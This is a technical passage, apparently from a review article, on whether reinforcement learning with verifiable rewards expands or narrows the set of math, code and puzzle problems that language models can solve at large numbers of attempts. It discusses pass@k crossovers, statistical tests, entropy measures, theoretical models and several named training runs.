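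The base model covers 75.3 percent of the 3,404 problems, and NVIDIA's ProRL-1.5B-v2 covers 71.6 percent. Version 2 gains 48 problems and loses 175, a split that is too uneven to be sampling noise and is strong evidence of a net loss. It has twelve more gains and twelve more losses than version 1, so both versions have a net loss of 127 problems and the same total coverage.

OLMo-2-1B is the exception in the table, with far more gains relative to its size and almost as many gains (83) as losses (104). If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven. Unlike the other comparisons, this one starts from a model that had already gone through preference training. It also uses only 256 attempts per problem, so some of the 83 gains may be problems that the base model solves once in several hundred attempts. The base model solves only 56 percent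 of the mathematics problems, which leaves much more to gain.

Wu and colleagues emphasize that few of the problems the trained models solved were new, at most 4 percent in any domain for models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. But the 7-billion-parameter base model already solved all but three of the 600 problems in AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC23 and MATH500, so no training method could have added more than three. ProRL-1.5B-v2 had more problems left to gain. Its base model failed 841, of which the trained model solved 48, or 5.7 percent. The trained model also failed 6.8 percent of the problems that the base model had solved. It lost more problems than it gained, but the rates of gain and loss were similar.

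The most quoted figures are from AIME 2024, where the base model solves 93.3 percent of the problems at 8,192 attempts and ProRL-1.5B-v1 solves 83.3 percent. The difference is three problems out of 30, so the confidence bands that Yang later computed for ProRL-1.5B matter. Lucky guesses are also a much bigger concern than in earlier studies, which used smaller values of k. Someone guessing at random among the 1,000 possible answers would have a 99.97 percent chance of hitting the right one within 8,192 attempts. The models don't guess uniformly, or they would have solved every problem, but a model whose wrong answers are more varied will still hit more right ones by accident.

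Lucky guessing is less likely to explain the results on the three programming benchmarks, where ProRL-1.5B-v1 lost 37 problems and gained 16. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the model lost 26 and gained 3. Lucky guessing may have inflated the losses there and on AIME, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

A separate experiment suggests that further training alone doesn't explain the losses. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problem set with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with DAPO. Over six mathematics benchmarks with 256 attempts per problem, the supervised model gained 101 problems and lost 50, while the DAPO model gained 48 and lost 112. The researchers attribute the difference to the training objective, but the supervised model also had complete solutions to imitate.

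### Where ProRL gained and lost puzzles

The clearest gains are in Reasoning Gym, where ProRL had trained on puzzles of the same kind. Wu and colleagues name four tasks:

- coloring a graph with 20 vertices so that no two connected vertices share a color;
- arc_1d, which requires finding the rule that transforms one row of numbers into another;
- Boxnet, a planning task whose answer is a structured list of moves;
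- Dice, which asks for a probability as a fraction.

The ProRL-trained model did worse than its base model at large k on other tasks, including counting animals' legs, working out family relationships and calculating powers of numbers. On the standard graph-coloring task and on generating palindromes, both models approached a perfect score, but the trained model needed fewer attempts.

Some of the apparent gains on such puzzles come from formatting. ProRL had learned the answer format that Reasoning Gym requires, and the base model often had not. Wu and colleagues therefore rewrote the prompts and the code that extracts the answers. Their version accepts a palindrome written with spaces between the letters, for example, and converts a power in a prime factorization into repeated multiplication. As a result, their scores differ from those ProRL's developers reported. Even after these corrections,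 they think learning to follow the format explains part of the gain on Dice and Boxnet.

Their other explanation is that the base model could already produce the pieces of a solution but rarely put them together. On the tasks with gains, the base model's success rate is low with one attempt but rises steadily with more. This suggests that it always had a small chance of success, which training then raised. Such a gain does not support ProRL's claim that the base model cannot reach these strategies.

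Wu and colleagues also used perplexity to measure how predictable other models' solutions were to the base model and to ProRL. On olympiad problems that only ProRL solved, perplexity on DeepSeek-R1's solutions fell from 1.41 for the base model to 1.28 for ProRL. On those that only the base model solved, it rose from 1.17 to 1.25. They infer that the gains came from low-probability outputs of the base model. Perplexity is weak evidence for this, as it was for Yue and colleagues' similar claim, but the figures fit the counts, since training made the reference solutions more predictable on the problems the model gained and less predictable on those it lost.

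### Why answers converge while wording varies more

ProRL's developers designed their recipe to preserve entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one option is certain and largest when all options are equally likely. Wu and colleagues measured entropy at two levels, using 32 samples per problem on five mathematics benchmarks. Token-level entropy is the average uncertainty about the next token. Answer-level entropy is calculated from the share of the 32 samples that reach each final answer.

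| Model | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per response | Token-level entropy | Answer-level entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (base) | 54.5 | 10,422 | 0.44 | 1.30 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 65.4 | 6,479 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 43.0 | 1,426 | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 61.3 | 4,989 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (base) | 69.2 | 7,745 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 75.2 | 6,995 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

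Answer-level entropy fell in every comparison, while token-level entropy rose for ProRL and DAPO and fell for AceReason-Nemotron. The two can move in opposite directions because many wordings lead to the same answer. Suppose one model writes a 100-token solution in which one token selects among four equally likely methods, each leading to a different answer, and the other tokens are fixed. Its token-level entropy averages 0.014, but its answer-level entropy is 1.39. Another model chooses between two equally likely synonyms at every token and always reaches the same answer. Its token-level entropy is 0.69 and its answer-level entropy is zero. The second model looks far more exploratory by token-level entropy, but sampling it more will never produce a new answer.

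Answer-level entropy can fall without any loss of coverage, since a model that is right more often gives the same answer more often. If half of a model's answers are right and the rest are spread evenly over 16 wrong ones, the entropy is 2.08. Raising accuracy to 90 percent, with the wrong answers as varied as before, lowers it to 0.60. Lower entropy is harmful when the model settles on one common wrong answer to a hard problem. The averages in the table mix the two cases.

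Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that RLVR always lowers the entropy of a model's full responses, but the proof contains a mistake. A base model that gives 90 percent probability to one wrong response and 1 percent to each of ten correct ones has an entropy of 0.56. If training moves all the probability equally to the ten correct responses, the entropy rises to 2.30. Full-response entropy also appears to have risen in DAPO-Qwen-32B, where a rough estimate, average length multiplied by token-level entropy, grew from about 260 to 1,450. Training can therefore make the text of a model's reasoning more varied while making its answers less varied.

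### What happens as training continues

Final checkpoints can't show whether a model lost its coverage early or late. Wu and colleagues addressed this by training ProRL's base model with DAPO for 300 steps and testing it every 30 steps, with 256 attempts per problem. Added up over six mathematics benchmarks, the changes relative to the base model were:

| Training steps | Problems gained | Problems lost |
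|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 38 |
| 120 | 26 | 36 |
| 210 | 18 | 64 |
| 300 | 12 | 90 |

Coverage barely changed between steps 30 and 120, but after that the gains shrank and the losses more than doubled. Most of the late losses were olympiad problems. The share of olympiad problems solved at least once fell from 88.0 percent before training to 79.7 percent at the end. More training worsened the balance of gains and losses in this run, as it had in Yue and colleagues' controlled runs.

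Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the same trend and tried to explain it in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and tested it on Minerva and OlympiadBench. Over the first 5 epochs, average pass@1 rose by about 11 points to 37.3 percent, while pass@256 fell from the base model's 79.7 percent to 75.2 percent. Over the next 15, pass@1 rose only to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell by about as much again, to 70.6 percent.

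In their explanation, a small increase in a problem's success rate p raises its pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times that increase. For p = 1/8 and k = 256, this factor is practically zero because the model is already almost certain to solve the problem in 256 attempts. A problem that the model solves at least once in eight training attempts therefore usually has little left to add to coverage. Ordinary training keeps working on such problems anyway, and each update also makes the model's outputs less varied, which can hurt its chances on problems it rarely solves.

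Two experiments support this account. Chen and colleagues first followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model stopped solving a growing number of other problems. Part of this gain could be noise, since 256 failures do not rule out a small success rate. They then trained only on problems that the current model had failed in all eight attempts, which raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. GRPO learns nothing when every attempt in a group fails, but their version gives each failed attempt a negative reward. This makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and all other answers more likely, including correct ones that the model has not yet sampled.

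They turned this into a training method that ignores problems that can add little more to coverage. The trained model's pass@256 was 0.4 points above the base model's on MATH500, 0.2 points above on Minerva and equal on OlympiadBench. On AIME 2025 it was 10 points higher, or three of the exam's 30 problems. Pass@1 rose substantially, by 8.6 points on OlympiadBench and 12.7 on Minerva. The method seems to prevent the usual loss of coverage, but it hardly expanded what the model could solve outside AIME 2025.

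At a much larger scale, coverage rose instead. In July 2026, Tang and colleagues trained a purely pretrained model with a trillion parameters, about 63 billion of them active per token. Much like ProRL, they used a KL penalty and updated the reference model every 400 steps. They also gradually raised the limit on response length from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call these phases discovery and sharpening.

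The early rise is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can only narrow a model's coverage, but it doesn't show what the model learned. Tang and colleagues say that their starting model rarely writes step-by-step reasoning, and that training unlocked patterns that were dormant after pretraining. Part of the reward was for using the required format. A model that learns to work through a problem and finish with a readable answer could solve many more problems without learning any new mathematics. The later plateau might reflect a limit of either the method or the test, because a model that reaches 89 percent on AIME 2024 in one attempt has little room to improve at 1,024 attempts. Tang and colleagues see it as a limit of the method and call pretraining a "rigid upper bound" on what this kind of training can achieve.

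*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes the opposite order, in which early training exploits what the model already does well and may narrow coverage, and prolonged training then encourages exploration and genuine expansion. This would support the argument that earlier studies stopped too soon, but the runs above don't follow that pattern. The trillion-parameter model gained coverage at the start, and the smaller models lost more coverage the longer they trained.

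### What differs between the runs

Cheng and colleagues' own models made gains at large k without a long training run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B using GRPO without a KL penalty on GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. At 512 problems per step, the 7B model trained for about 540 steps and the 32B model for about 360.

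On AIME 2024, the pass@k curves of the smaller model and its base model cross at k = 64, but the larger model stays ahead of its base model throughout. Both trained models also stay ahead on Zebra Puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where and owns what from a list of clues. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining data contain fewer such puzzles than mathematics problems, and that models therefore have more left to learn about the puzzles during reinforcement learning.

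In a further experiment, which supports their view, the researchers trained models on 3,000 problems from a single domain and tested them on all six. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training problems came from another domain, whereas scores in logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only with training in the same domain. If training on unrelated problems raises a score, the model probably had the ability already. A need for same-domain training is weaker evidence that the ability was missing, because such training also teaches the domain's answer format. Three other 7-billion-parameter models, trained mainly on mathematics and science, scored 1 percent or less on Zebra Puzzles, although the test gives partial credit. A random solution in the right format should get some entries right, so these models probably failed to produce a readable answer.

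| Run | Starting model | Length | KL penalty | Result at large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | Distilled, 1.5B | Prolonged | Yes, with resets | Net loss on 13 benchmarks, gains on some puzzles |
| Chen and colleagues | Mathematical, 7B | 140 steps | No | Falls throughout |
| GURU-7B | Pretrained, 7B | About 540 steps | No | Crossover on AIME, gains on Zebra Puzzles |
| GURU-32B | Pretrained, 32B | About 360 steps | No | Ahead on both |
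| Ring-Zero | Pretrained, 1T | 3,600 steps | Yes, with resets | Rises, then levels off |

The number of training steps does not separate the runs that gained coverage from those that lost it. ProRL and Ring-Zero both trained for many steps and used resets, but ProRL lost coverage overall and Ring-Zero gained it. Their base models may explain the difference better. ProRL's base model had already learned long-form reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and solved 93 percent of AIME 2024 with enough attempts, so training could gain few problems there and lose many. Ring-Zero's base model had not yet learned to reason at length. Model size could matter too, as the results for the two GURU models suggest.

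Repetition is another possible explanation. Yue and colleagues trained on their 2,000 problems roughly 58 times and Chen and colleagues on theirs 20 times, while the GURU models were trained on each problem only two or three times. Repeated training on the same problems keeps strengthening solutions that the model has already mastered, and Chen and colleagues attribute the damage to this. But none of these studies varied the amount of repetition while holding the number of steps fixed, and GURU-7B still fell behind on AIME despite the low repetition.

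Some of the lost coverage may also depend on the sampling settings. In their main evaluations, Cheng and colleagues used a top-p of 0.7, which discards more unlikely tokens than the 0.95 that Yue and colleagues used. When Cheng and colleagues raised top-p or the temperature, the trained model solved more problems at large k. Training had therefore made the solutions to some problems rare enough for the sampler to discard, without removing them from the model.

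## The 2026 statistical re-examination of the crossing curves

At large k, the gap between a base model and its trained version is usually only a few problems out of hundreds, so some of the crossovers described above could be sampling noise. Earlier studies plotted their curves either without error bars or with a separate bar at each k. In September 2026, Yang published a statistical test for crossovers, applied it to public models, and investigated why trained models stop solving certain problems.

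### Why separate error bars cannot establish a crossover

A crossover requires both an early lead and a later deficit on the same curve. A 95 percent error bar at a single k applies only to that k, so searching 128 such bars for one that falls below zero will produce too many false alarms.

A long run of points below zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because neighboring points such as pass@127 and pass@128 reuse the same samples and are almost perfectly correlated. If the base model happens to solve a hard problem once and the trained model happens to miss it, the whole right-hand end of the curve drops.

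Yang therefore tests the difference

D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the base model,

taking the difference on each problem before averaging. This pairing removes the variation that comes from some problems being hard for both models. To estimate how far chance could move the curve, Yang multiplies each problem's deviation from the average by a random number, adds up the results and repeats this 4,000 times. Each problem keeps the same random number at every k, so neighboring points move together in the simulation as they do in the data. The largest deviations determine the width of a band that should contain the entire true curve 95 percent of the time.

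A crossover counts as established only if the whole band lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k. A simpler correction, which treats every k as a separate test, would also prevent false alarms, but it misses more real deficits. In simulations based on ProRL, it detected a real deficit 11 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Yang's method.

### Public models at the usual token limits

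Yang first tested nine public RLVR models with limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. They included ProRL-1.5B, the four SimpleRLZoo models that Yue and colleagues had used, and DeepScaleR-1.5B, which started from the same distilled base model as ProRL. Half of the 1,000 test problems came from MATH500 and half from DeepScaleR's training data.

Six of the nine curves cross visibly, but only the one for the SimpleRLZoo version of Qwen2.5-7B passes the test. The top of its band is below zero from k = 114 onward, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result is no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

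A crossover may still exist when the test fails to detect one. Yang estimates that 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each would reveal a loss as small as ProRL's only 21 percent of the time, and that a reliable test would need about 8,000 problems. Adding problems helps much more than adding attempts, because more attempts reduce the noise within each problem but can't correct for an unlucky choice of problems. For DeepScaleR, about a million samples spread over 4,000 problems would detect the loss 88 percent of the time under a strict threshold, compared with 49 percent if they were spread over 1,000.

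The token limit can also change the result, because base models often write longer answers than their trained versions and lose more of them to the limit. DeepScaleR shows the effect on the same 1,000 problems:

| Token limit | Base answers cut off (%) | Trained answers cut off (%) | Difference at k = 1 (points) | Difference at largest k (points) | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 30.6 | 12.2 | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) | None |
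| 16k | 15.5 | 1.9 | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | Visible, not established |
| 32k | 5.6 | 0.4 | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | Established |

The 8k-token limit hides the crossover by cutting off the base model's answers before they finish. It also exaggerates the benefit of training, since more than half of the 19-point gain on the first attempt disappears when the base model has enough tokens to finish.

A token limit can also bias the comparison against the trained models. On programming problems, a 2,000-token limit cut off half of the base model's answers but 61 to 82 percent of those from DeepScaleR and ProRL. Both trained models then scored below the base model at every k up to 64, although with an 8,000-token limit they had been ahead on the first attempt and showed no established loss. This problem affects the SimpleRLZoo pairs much less, because fewer than 2 percent of the answers from the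 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter pairs reached the limit.

### New problems and a longer limit

For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that do not appear in DeepScaleR's training data, raised the token limit to 32,768 and drew 128 samples per problem from each model. Yang fixed the analysis before sampling. At 128 attempts, D(k) equals the number of problems gained minus the number locked (solved only by the base model), divided by 1,060, so the gains in the table can be calculated from Yang's other figures.

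| Trained model | Base accuracy (%) | Trained accuracy (%) | Gained | Locked | First loss (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60 | 68 | 12 | 33 | k = 11 to 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60 | 72 | 11 | 33 | k = 12 to 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 74 | 80 | 22 | 14 | None established |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74 | 78 | 21 | 22 | None established |

The crossover is established for both 1.5-billion-parameter models, which score about 2 points below their base model at 128 attempts. The length limit still cuts off 7.8 percent of the base model's answers, compared with less than 1 percent of the trained models' answers. Because these cutoffs hurt the base model, they can't explain its lead at 128 attempts, but they could exaggerate the trained models' lead at few attempts. Yang checked this for DeepScaleR by counting some of the base model's cut-off answers as correct, and the crossover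 remained even when 83 percent were counted that way.

Neither of the two 7-billion-parameter models shows an established loss. AceReason-Nemotron stays ahead of its base model at every k up to 128, and Skywork-OR1 ends almost level with its own. Skywork-OR1 reaches the limit more often than its base model, which makes its result at large k look slightly worse than it should.

These results don't rule out a crossover beyond 128 attempts. Wu and colleagues drew up to 8,192 samples per problem on a wider set of benchmarks and found that both of these models lost more problems than they gained. Two pairs at each size are also too few to show that size explains the difference. The smaller models share a weaker base model, and different groups trained the four models.

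### Problems that start alike and end far apart

A common explanation of the crossover assumes that a problem's success rate before training determines its success rate afterwards. On this account, training makes easy problems easier and problems below some threshold harder, and the base model scores higher at large k because it has a higher success rate on the hardest problems.

Yang found that problems the base model solves equally often can have very different solve rates after reinforcement learning. The base model shared by DeepScaleR and ProRL solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. When Yang split ProRL's samples into halves of 64, ProRL solved the first problem 53 times in one half and 52 in the other, and never solved the second, so sampling noise in ProRL's results can't explain the difference.

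The general test uses the same idea. Yang fits the curve that best predicts the trained success rate from the base rate, then measures how far each problem departs from it in two independent halves of the data. If a single curve applied to all problems, the departures would be mostly noise. A problem above the curve in one half would then be no more likely to be above it in the other. For ProRL, the departures in the two halves correlate at 0.89. Yang rejects the single curve in all 20 datasets tested, which include programming problems and models trained by supervised fine-tuning.

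This spread lowers pass@k even when the average success rate rises. Suppose the base model solves two problems in 1 percent of attempts each. Training raises one rate to 5 percent and lowers the other to 0.01 percent, so the average rises to about 2.5 percent. The base model's pass@256 is 0.92. The trained model is almost certain to solve the first problem within 256 attempts but has only a 2.5 percent chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 0.51. If both rates had risen to 2.5 percent, pass@256 would have been above 0.99.

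This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The function 1 − (1 − q)^k flattens as q grows, so the gain on a problem that becomes easy can't make up for the loss on another that becomes nearly impossible. At k = 1 the function is a straight line, so the spread of q across problems has no effect on ordinary accuracy.

To measure how much of the crossover comes from the spread in trained success rates among problems with the same base rate, Yang replaced those rates with their average. ProRL's crossover disappeared, while DeepScaleR's moved from k = 23 to k = 51 and its deficit at 128 attempts shrank from 2.0 points to 0.5. The spread therefore accounts for all of ProRL's loss and most of DeepScaleR's. Yang also found that training raises the average success rate on hard problems, which contradicts the idea that it makes them uniformly harder.

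### How a dominant wrong answer can grow

In the idealized update derived earlier, two problems with the same base success rate always end up with the same trained rate. Yang considers a variant, known from theoretical work, that also raises the base probabilities to a power a before applying the reward:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^a exp(r(y)/b).

This is called tempering. Setting a = 1 gives the earlier formula, and setting a above 1 makes likely outputs even more likely, whether or not they are correct.

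Let p be the base success rate and q the trained one. The correct outputs have a combined weight of exp(1/b) p^a M_c, and the wrong ones have a combined weight of (1 − p)^a M_w. Here M_c is the sum of (π₀(y)/p)^a over the correct outputs, and M_w is the sum of (π₀(y)/(1 − p))^a over the wrong ones. Dividing the first weight by the second and taking logarithms gives

log(q/(1 − q)) = a log(p/(1 − p)) + 1/b + log(M_c/M_w).

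When a = 1, both sums equal 1 and the last term is zero. When a > 1, each sum is close to 1 if one output has nearly all the probability in its group, and much smaller if many outputs share it. Two problems with the same p can therefore have different values of q, depending on how the wrong answers are distributed.

Suppose each of two problems has one correct output with probability 0.1. The first has a single wrong output with probability 0.9, and the second has ninety wrong outputs with probability 0.01 each. With b = 1, the trained success rates are:

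| Wrong outputs | Base success rate | Trained, a = 1 | Trained, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Ninety at 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

On the first problem, squaring the dominant wrong answer's share of 0.9 gives 0.81, which outweighs the reward for the correct answer. On the second, squaring the ninety wrong answers' shares of 0.01 gives a total of only 0.009, and their combined share falls from 90 percent to about 25 percent.

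The formula is exact for this idealized optimum, but the ordinary GRPO objective contains no such exponent. The exponent represents whatever makes real training favor outputs that are already likely. The example also treats each answer as a single output, although a model can reach the same answer through a huge number of texts. This assumes that training treats all the texts leading to one answer roughly as a unit.

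### The locked problems

The models' answers to locked problems fit this account. Yang examined DeepScaleR's 33 locked problems and ProRL's 33 at the 32k limit, plus 22 from ProRL's earlier evaluation at 16k. More than 99 percent of the trained models' answers ended normally with a readable result, and Yang found no correct answers that the verifier missed. The most common wrong answer made up 51 to 58 percent of the responses at 32k and 88 percent at 16k, compared with 32 percent on similarly hard problems that had not locked. In about half the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer.

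One problem asks for a probability whose correct value is 179/250. Solving it requires noticing that certain corner regions overlap, because 3/5 + 3/5 is greater than 1. A trained model worked this out but then dropped the step and answered 89/125, which ignores the overlap. It gave this wrong answer in 125 of 128 attempts.

Yang also tested whether a good start could rescue a locked problem. For nine problems that ProRL persistently failed, Yang gave it the beginning of a correct solution from the base model and sampled 32 continuations at each length:

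| Tokens of correct solution supplied | Successful continuations |
|---|---|
| 8 to 128 | 0% |
| 512 | 0.7% |
| 2,048 | 2.3% |
| 4,096 | 17.2% |

Even when given 4,096 tokens, nearly the whole solution, ProRL never finished five of the problems correctly, so its wrong answers don't depend only on how it starts. ProRL might have done better with beginnings in its own style, since training had moved that style away from the base model's.

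Some of the problems counted as locked are ones the model can still solve, but only rarely. If a model solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average, it has a 37 percent chance of failing all 128 attempts. Of the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once, DeepScaleR never solved 59 percent and ProRL never solved 44 percent, so chance could account for many of these losses. Chance explains the gains less well, because the trained models' median success rate on the problems they did solve in this group was seven times the base model's rate.

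Yang drew 4,352 samples for each of ProRL's 22 locked problems at 16k, including 2,048 without the top-p cutoff, which discards unlikely tokens. ProRL solved nine of the problems at least once and never solved the other 13. Its success rate on each of those 13 is probably below 0.07 percent, and the cutoff can't explain the failures because they also occurred without it.

Yang concludes that the locked problems, 2 to 3 percent of the total, account for the entire loss at large k. The main evidence is that the crossovers vanish when Yang removes these problems. But at the largest k this has to happen, because removing every problem the trained model lost and keeping every problem it gained can't leave it behind the base model. The crossovers remained when Yang instead removed the same number of hard problems, chosen without looking at the trained model's results, but this comparison doesn't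 address the circularity. The repeated wrong answers and the deeper sampling are better evidence that something unusual happens on the locked problems.

### Controlled runs up to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training method, so Yang trained five versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO for 100 updates on a pool of 8,000 problems. Three of these differed in the number of attempts per problem, and the fourth had a KL penalty one-tenth as strong. The fifth used supervised fine-tuning for 132 updates on the 1,405 problems in the pool that came with written solutions.

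Yang tested all of them on 3,000 new problems. Every model first made 256 attempts per problem, and the 700 hardest problems then received 4,096 fresh attempts. On the first attempt, GRPO with groups of eight gained 23 points over the base model and supervised fine-tuning gained 12. At large k the order reversed:

| Training | First k behind the base model | Net problems at k = 4,096 | 95% band |
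|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −10 | −29 to +9 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −17 | −37 to +3 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −16 | −36 to +4 |
| GRPO, groups of 4, weak KL penalty | 216 | −14 | −33 to +5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | +24 | +7 to +41 |

In the point estimates, all four GRPO models fall behind the base model near k = 200 and stay behind. The crossover is established only for the version with groups of eight, which first falls behind between k = 95 and k = 791. At k = 4,096, the band for each GRPO model's difference from the base model includes zero. The four comparisons use the same base model samples, so if the base model did unusually well by chance, all four GRPO models would look worse.

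Supervised fine-tuning's lead is more secure, since its band stays above zero at every k. It fits an experiment by Wu and colleagues, which found net gains from supervised training and net losses from RLVR. But the supervised model was trained to imitate written solutions, which may have contained methods that the base model lacked. The limit of 3,072 tokens may also have helped, since a model that learned to write shorter solutions would gain just from having fewer answers cut off. In another of Yang's comparisons at about this limit, 12.8 percent of answers from the same base model were cut off.

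Both methods also reduced the variety of answers, GRPO more than supervised training. In 256 attempts, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers per problem, the supervised model 8.6, and the GRPO models about four. Changing the group size or weakening the KL penalty made little difference.

Yang also tried to predict the results at k = 4,096 from the first 256 attempts. The prediction put the GRPO model with groups of four ahead of the base model and the supervised model behind the base model, but the later samples showed the reverse. Claims about thousands of attempts require thousands of samples, because problems with success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 will both usually show no successes in 256 attempts, yet at 4,096 attempts a model will almost certainly solve the first and fail the second.

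### A theorem about the price of pass@1

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that losses like these are unavoidable under certain conditions. In the October paper's model, a language model has a fixed set of strategies and uses each for a certain share of its attempts, whatever the problem. If strategy j has share w_j and solves problem x with probability q_xj, the success rate on the problem is

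p_x = Σ w_j q_xj.

Training multiplies each strategy's share by a factor that grows exponentially with its average success over all problems, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Strategies that work well on average gain share from the others.

The first assumption, exclusive specialization, is that each strategy can solve some group of problems that no other strategy can. The shares always add up to 1, so any change in them that raises pass@1 also lowers at least one strategy's share, which lowers the success rate on the problems that only that strategy can solve.

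It would not be enough for each strategy to be the best on some problem. In one of Liu's examples, two specialists each solve their own problem every time and the other's 90 percent of the time, while a generalist solves both 96 percent of the time. Moving share from the specialists to the generalist in the right proportion improves one problem and leaves the other unchanged.

A loss on one problem doesn't necessarily produce a crossover in the average. To get one, Liu adds a second assumption, fine coverage, that the problems with the lowest base success rate are solvable only by strategies whose average success is below the base model's pass@1. Training always reduces these strategies' share, so the hardest problems become harder. At large enough k, these problems dominate the comparison and the trained model falls behind the base model.

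A small example shows the effect of the second assumption. Strategy A solves each of eight problems with probability 0.5, strategy B solves each of two others with probability 0.1, and the base model uses each strategy half the time. Its success rate is therefore 0.25 on A's problems and 0.05 on B's. If training raises A's share to 60 percent, the rates become 0.30 and 0.04. Pass@1 rises from 0.21 to 0.25, but after about a dozen attempts the trained model's pass@k is lower than the base model's.

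If B instead solves its two problems with probability 0.9, the hardest problems for the base model are A's, and the second assumption fails. The same training raises the success rate on A's problems from 0.25 to 0.30 and lowers it on B's from 0.45 to 0.36, yet the trained model has the higher pass@k at every k. If training continues until A's share reaches 90 percent, the success rate on B's problems falls to 0.09 and a crossover appears. The second assumption therefore guarantees a crossover however little the model has trained, but a crossover can also occur without it.

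Liu checked the theorem on simulated cases. All 400 that met the second assumption had a crossover. For cases where a successful strategy also covers the hardest problems, Liu reports no crossovers in 400 in the main text, but crossovers in 15 percent in the appendix. In the appendix, Liu also assumes that every strategy has some chance of solving every problem. This contradicts both of the main assumptions, though the arguments above work without it. The only evidence from a language model is a published GRPO curve for Qwen2.5-7B, in which the trained model trails its base model by 0.8 points at the largest of five values of k. Yang's results show that a single deficit of that size is weak evidence.

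The 7-billion-parameter models in Yang's test fit the distinction between the two kinds of loss. AceReason-Nemotron failed 14 problems that its base model had solved, but it solved 22 that the base model had not and stayed ahead overall. This is consistent with the theorem when the second assumption fails. But it doesn't test the theorem, because the theorem predicts a crossover only at some sufficiently large k, and Yang stopped at 128.

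Liu also concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen what a model can solve. That conclusion follows from the setup of Liu's theoretical model, in which the strategies and their success rates are fixed and training can change only how often each strategy is used. Liu proves that if every problem had its own separate policy, exact gradient training would never lower any success rate. Real language models fall somewhere between this case and Liu's theoretical model, since they can use different methods for different problems but use the same weights for all of them.

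### Interference between problems

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, studied what these shared weights do during training. When an update rewards or penalizes one solution, the logarithm of another solution's probability changes by approximately

learning rate × advantage × dot product of the two solutions' gradients.

A solution's gradient is the direction of weight change that raises its probability fastest. Rewarding one solution also makes another more likely if their gradients point in similar directions, and less likely if they point in opposite directions. Nguyen and colleagues call the second effect negative interference.

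They trained three models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tracked the probabilities of solutions the base model had written. As training went on, each update lowered the probability of the base model's correct solutions by a larger amount. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Between pairs of checkpoints, stronger interference was associated with larger drops in pass@128.

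This correlation doesn't prove that interference causes the drops, since both could grow with training. A trained model might also write correct solutions in a new style, which would make the base model's exact texts less likely without making the trained model's answers worse.

Their explanation of which problems the model gets worse at starts with how it learns from its own samples. Solutions it rarely writes rarely earn a reward, while common solutions earn rewards often. Penalties can make this worse. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.01, wrong answer A with probability 0.60 and wrong answer B with probability 0.39, and one small update penalizes only B. In a simple softmax model with one adjustable score per answer, the update makes A more likely and the correct answer slightly less likely, because the probability taken from B goes to A, which was already ahead.

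This explanation is incomplete for a single problem. Averaged over all possible samples, the updates would also penalize A, and the correct answer would gain probability, as Liu's result for separate policies implies. A lasting loss therefore requires small groups of samples, interference from other problems, or both. These effects might also cause the tempering in Yang's formula.

The Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Reasoning in language worked better on the training problems, so training made it more common. But code had been more accurate on Minerva, and the smaller model's pass@256 there fell from 70.7 to 65.1 percent as it stopped writing code. This closely resembles Liu's model, in which a strategy that works well on average displaces one that some problems need.

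Nguyen and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B also complicate Yang's findings about larger models. GRPO lowered its coverage on three of four benchmarks. The last column for each number of attempts gives the results of SELF, a training method that they propose:

| Benchmark | Base, 1 attempt | GRPO, 1 attempt | SELF, 1 attempt | Large k | Base, large k | GRPO, large k | SELF, large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
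| AIME 2024 | 16.9 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 1,024 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 89.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 14.6 | 1,024 | 67.6 | 58.6 | 72.0 |
| MATH500 | 59.7 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 256 | 96.0 | 92.8 | 97.8 |
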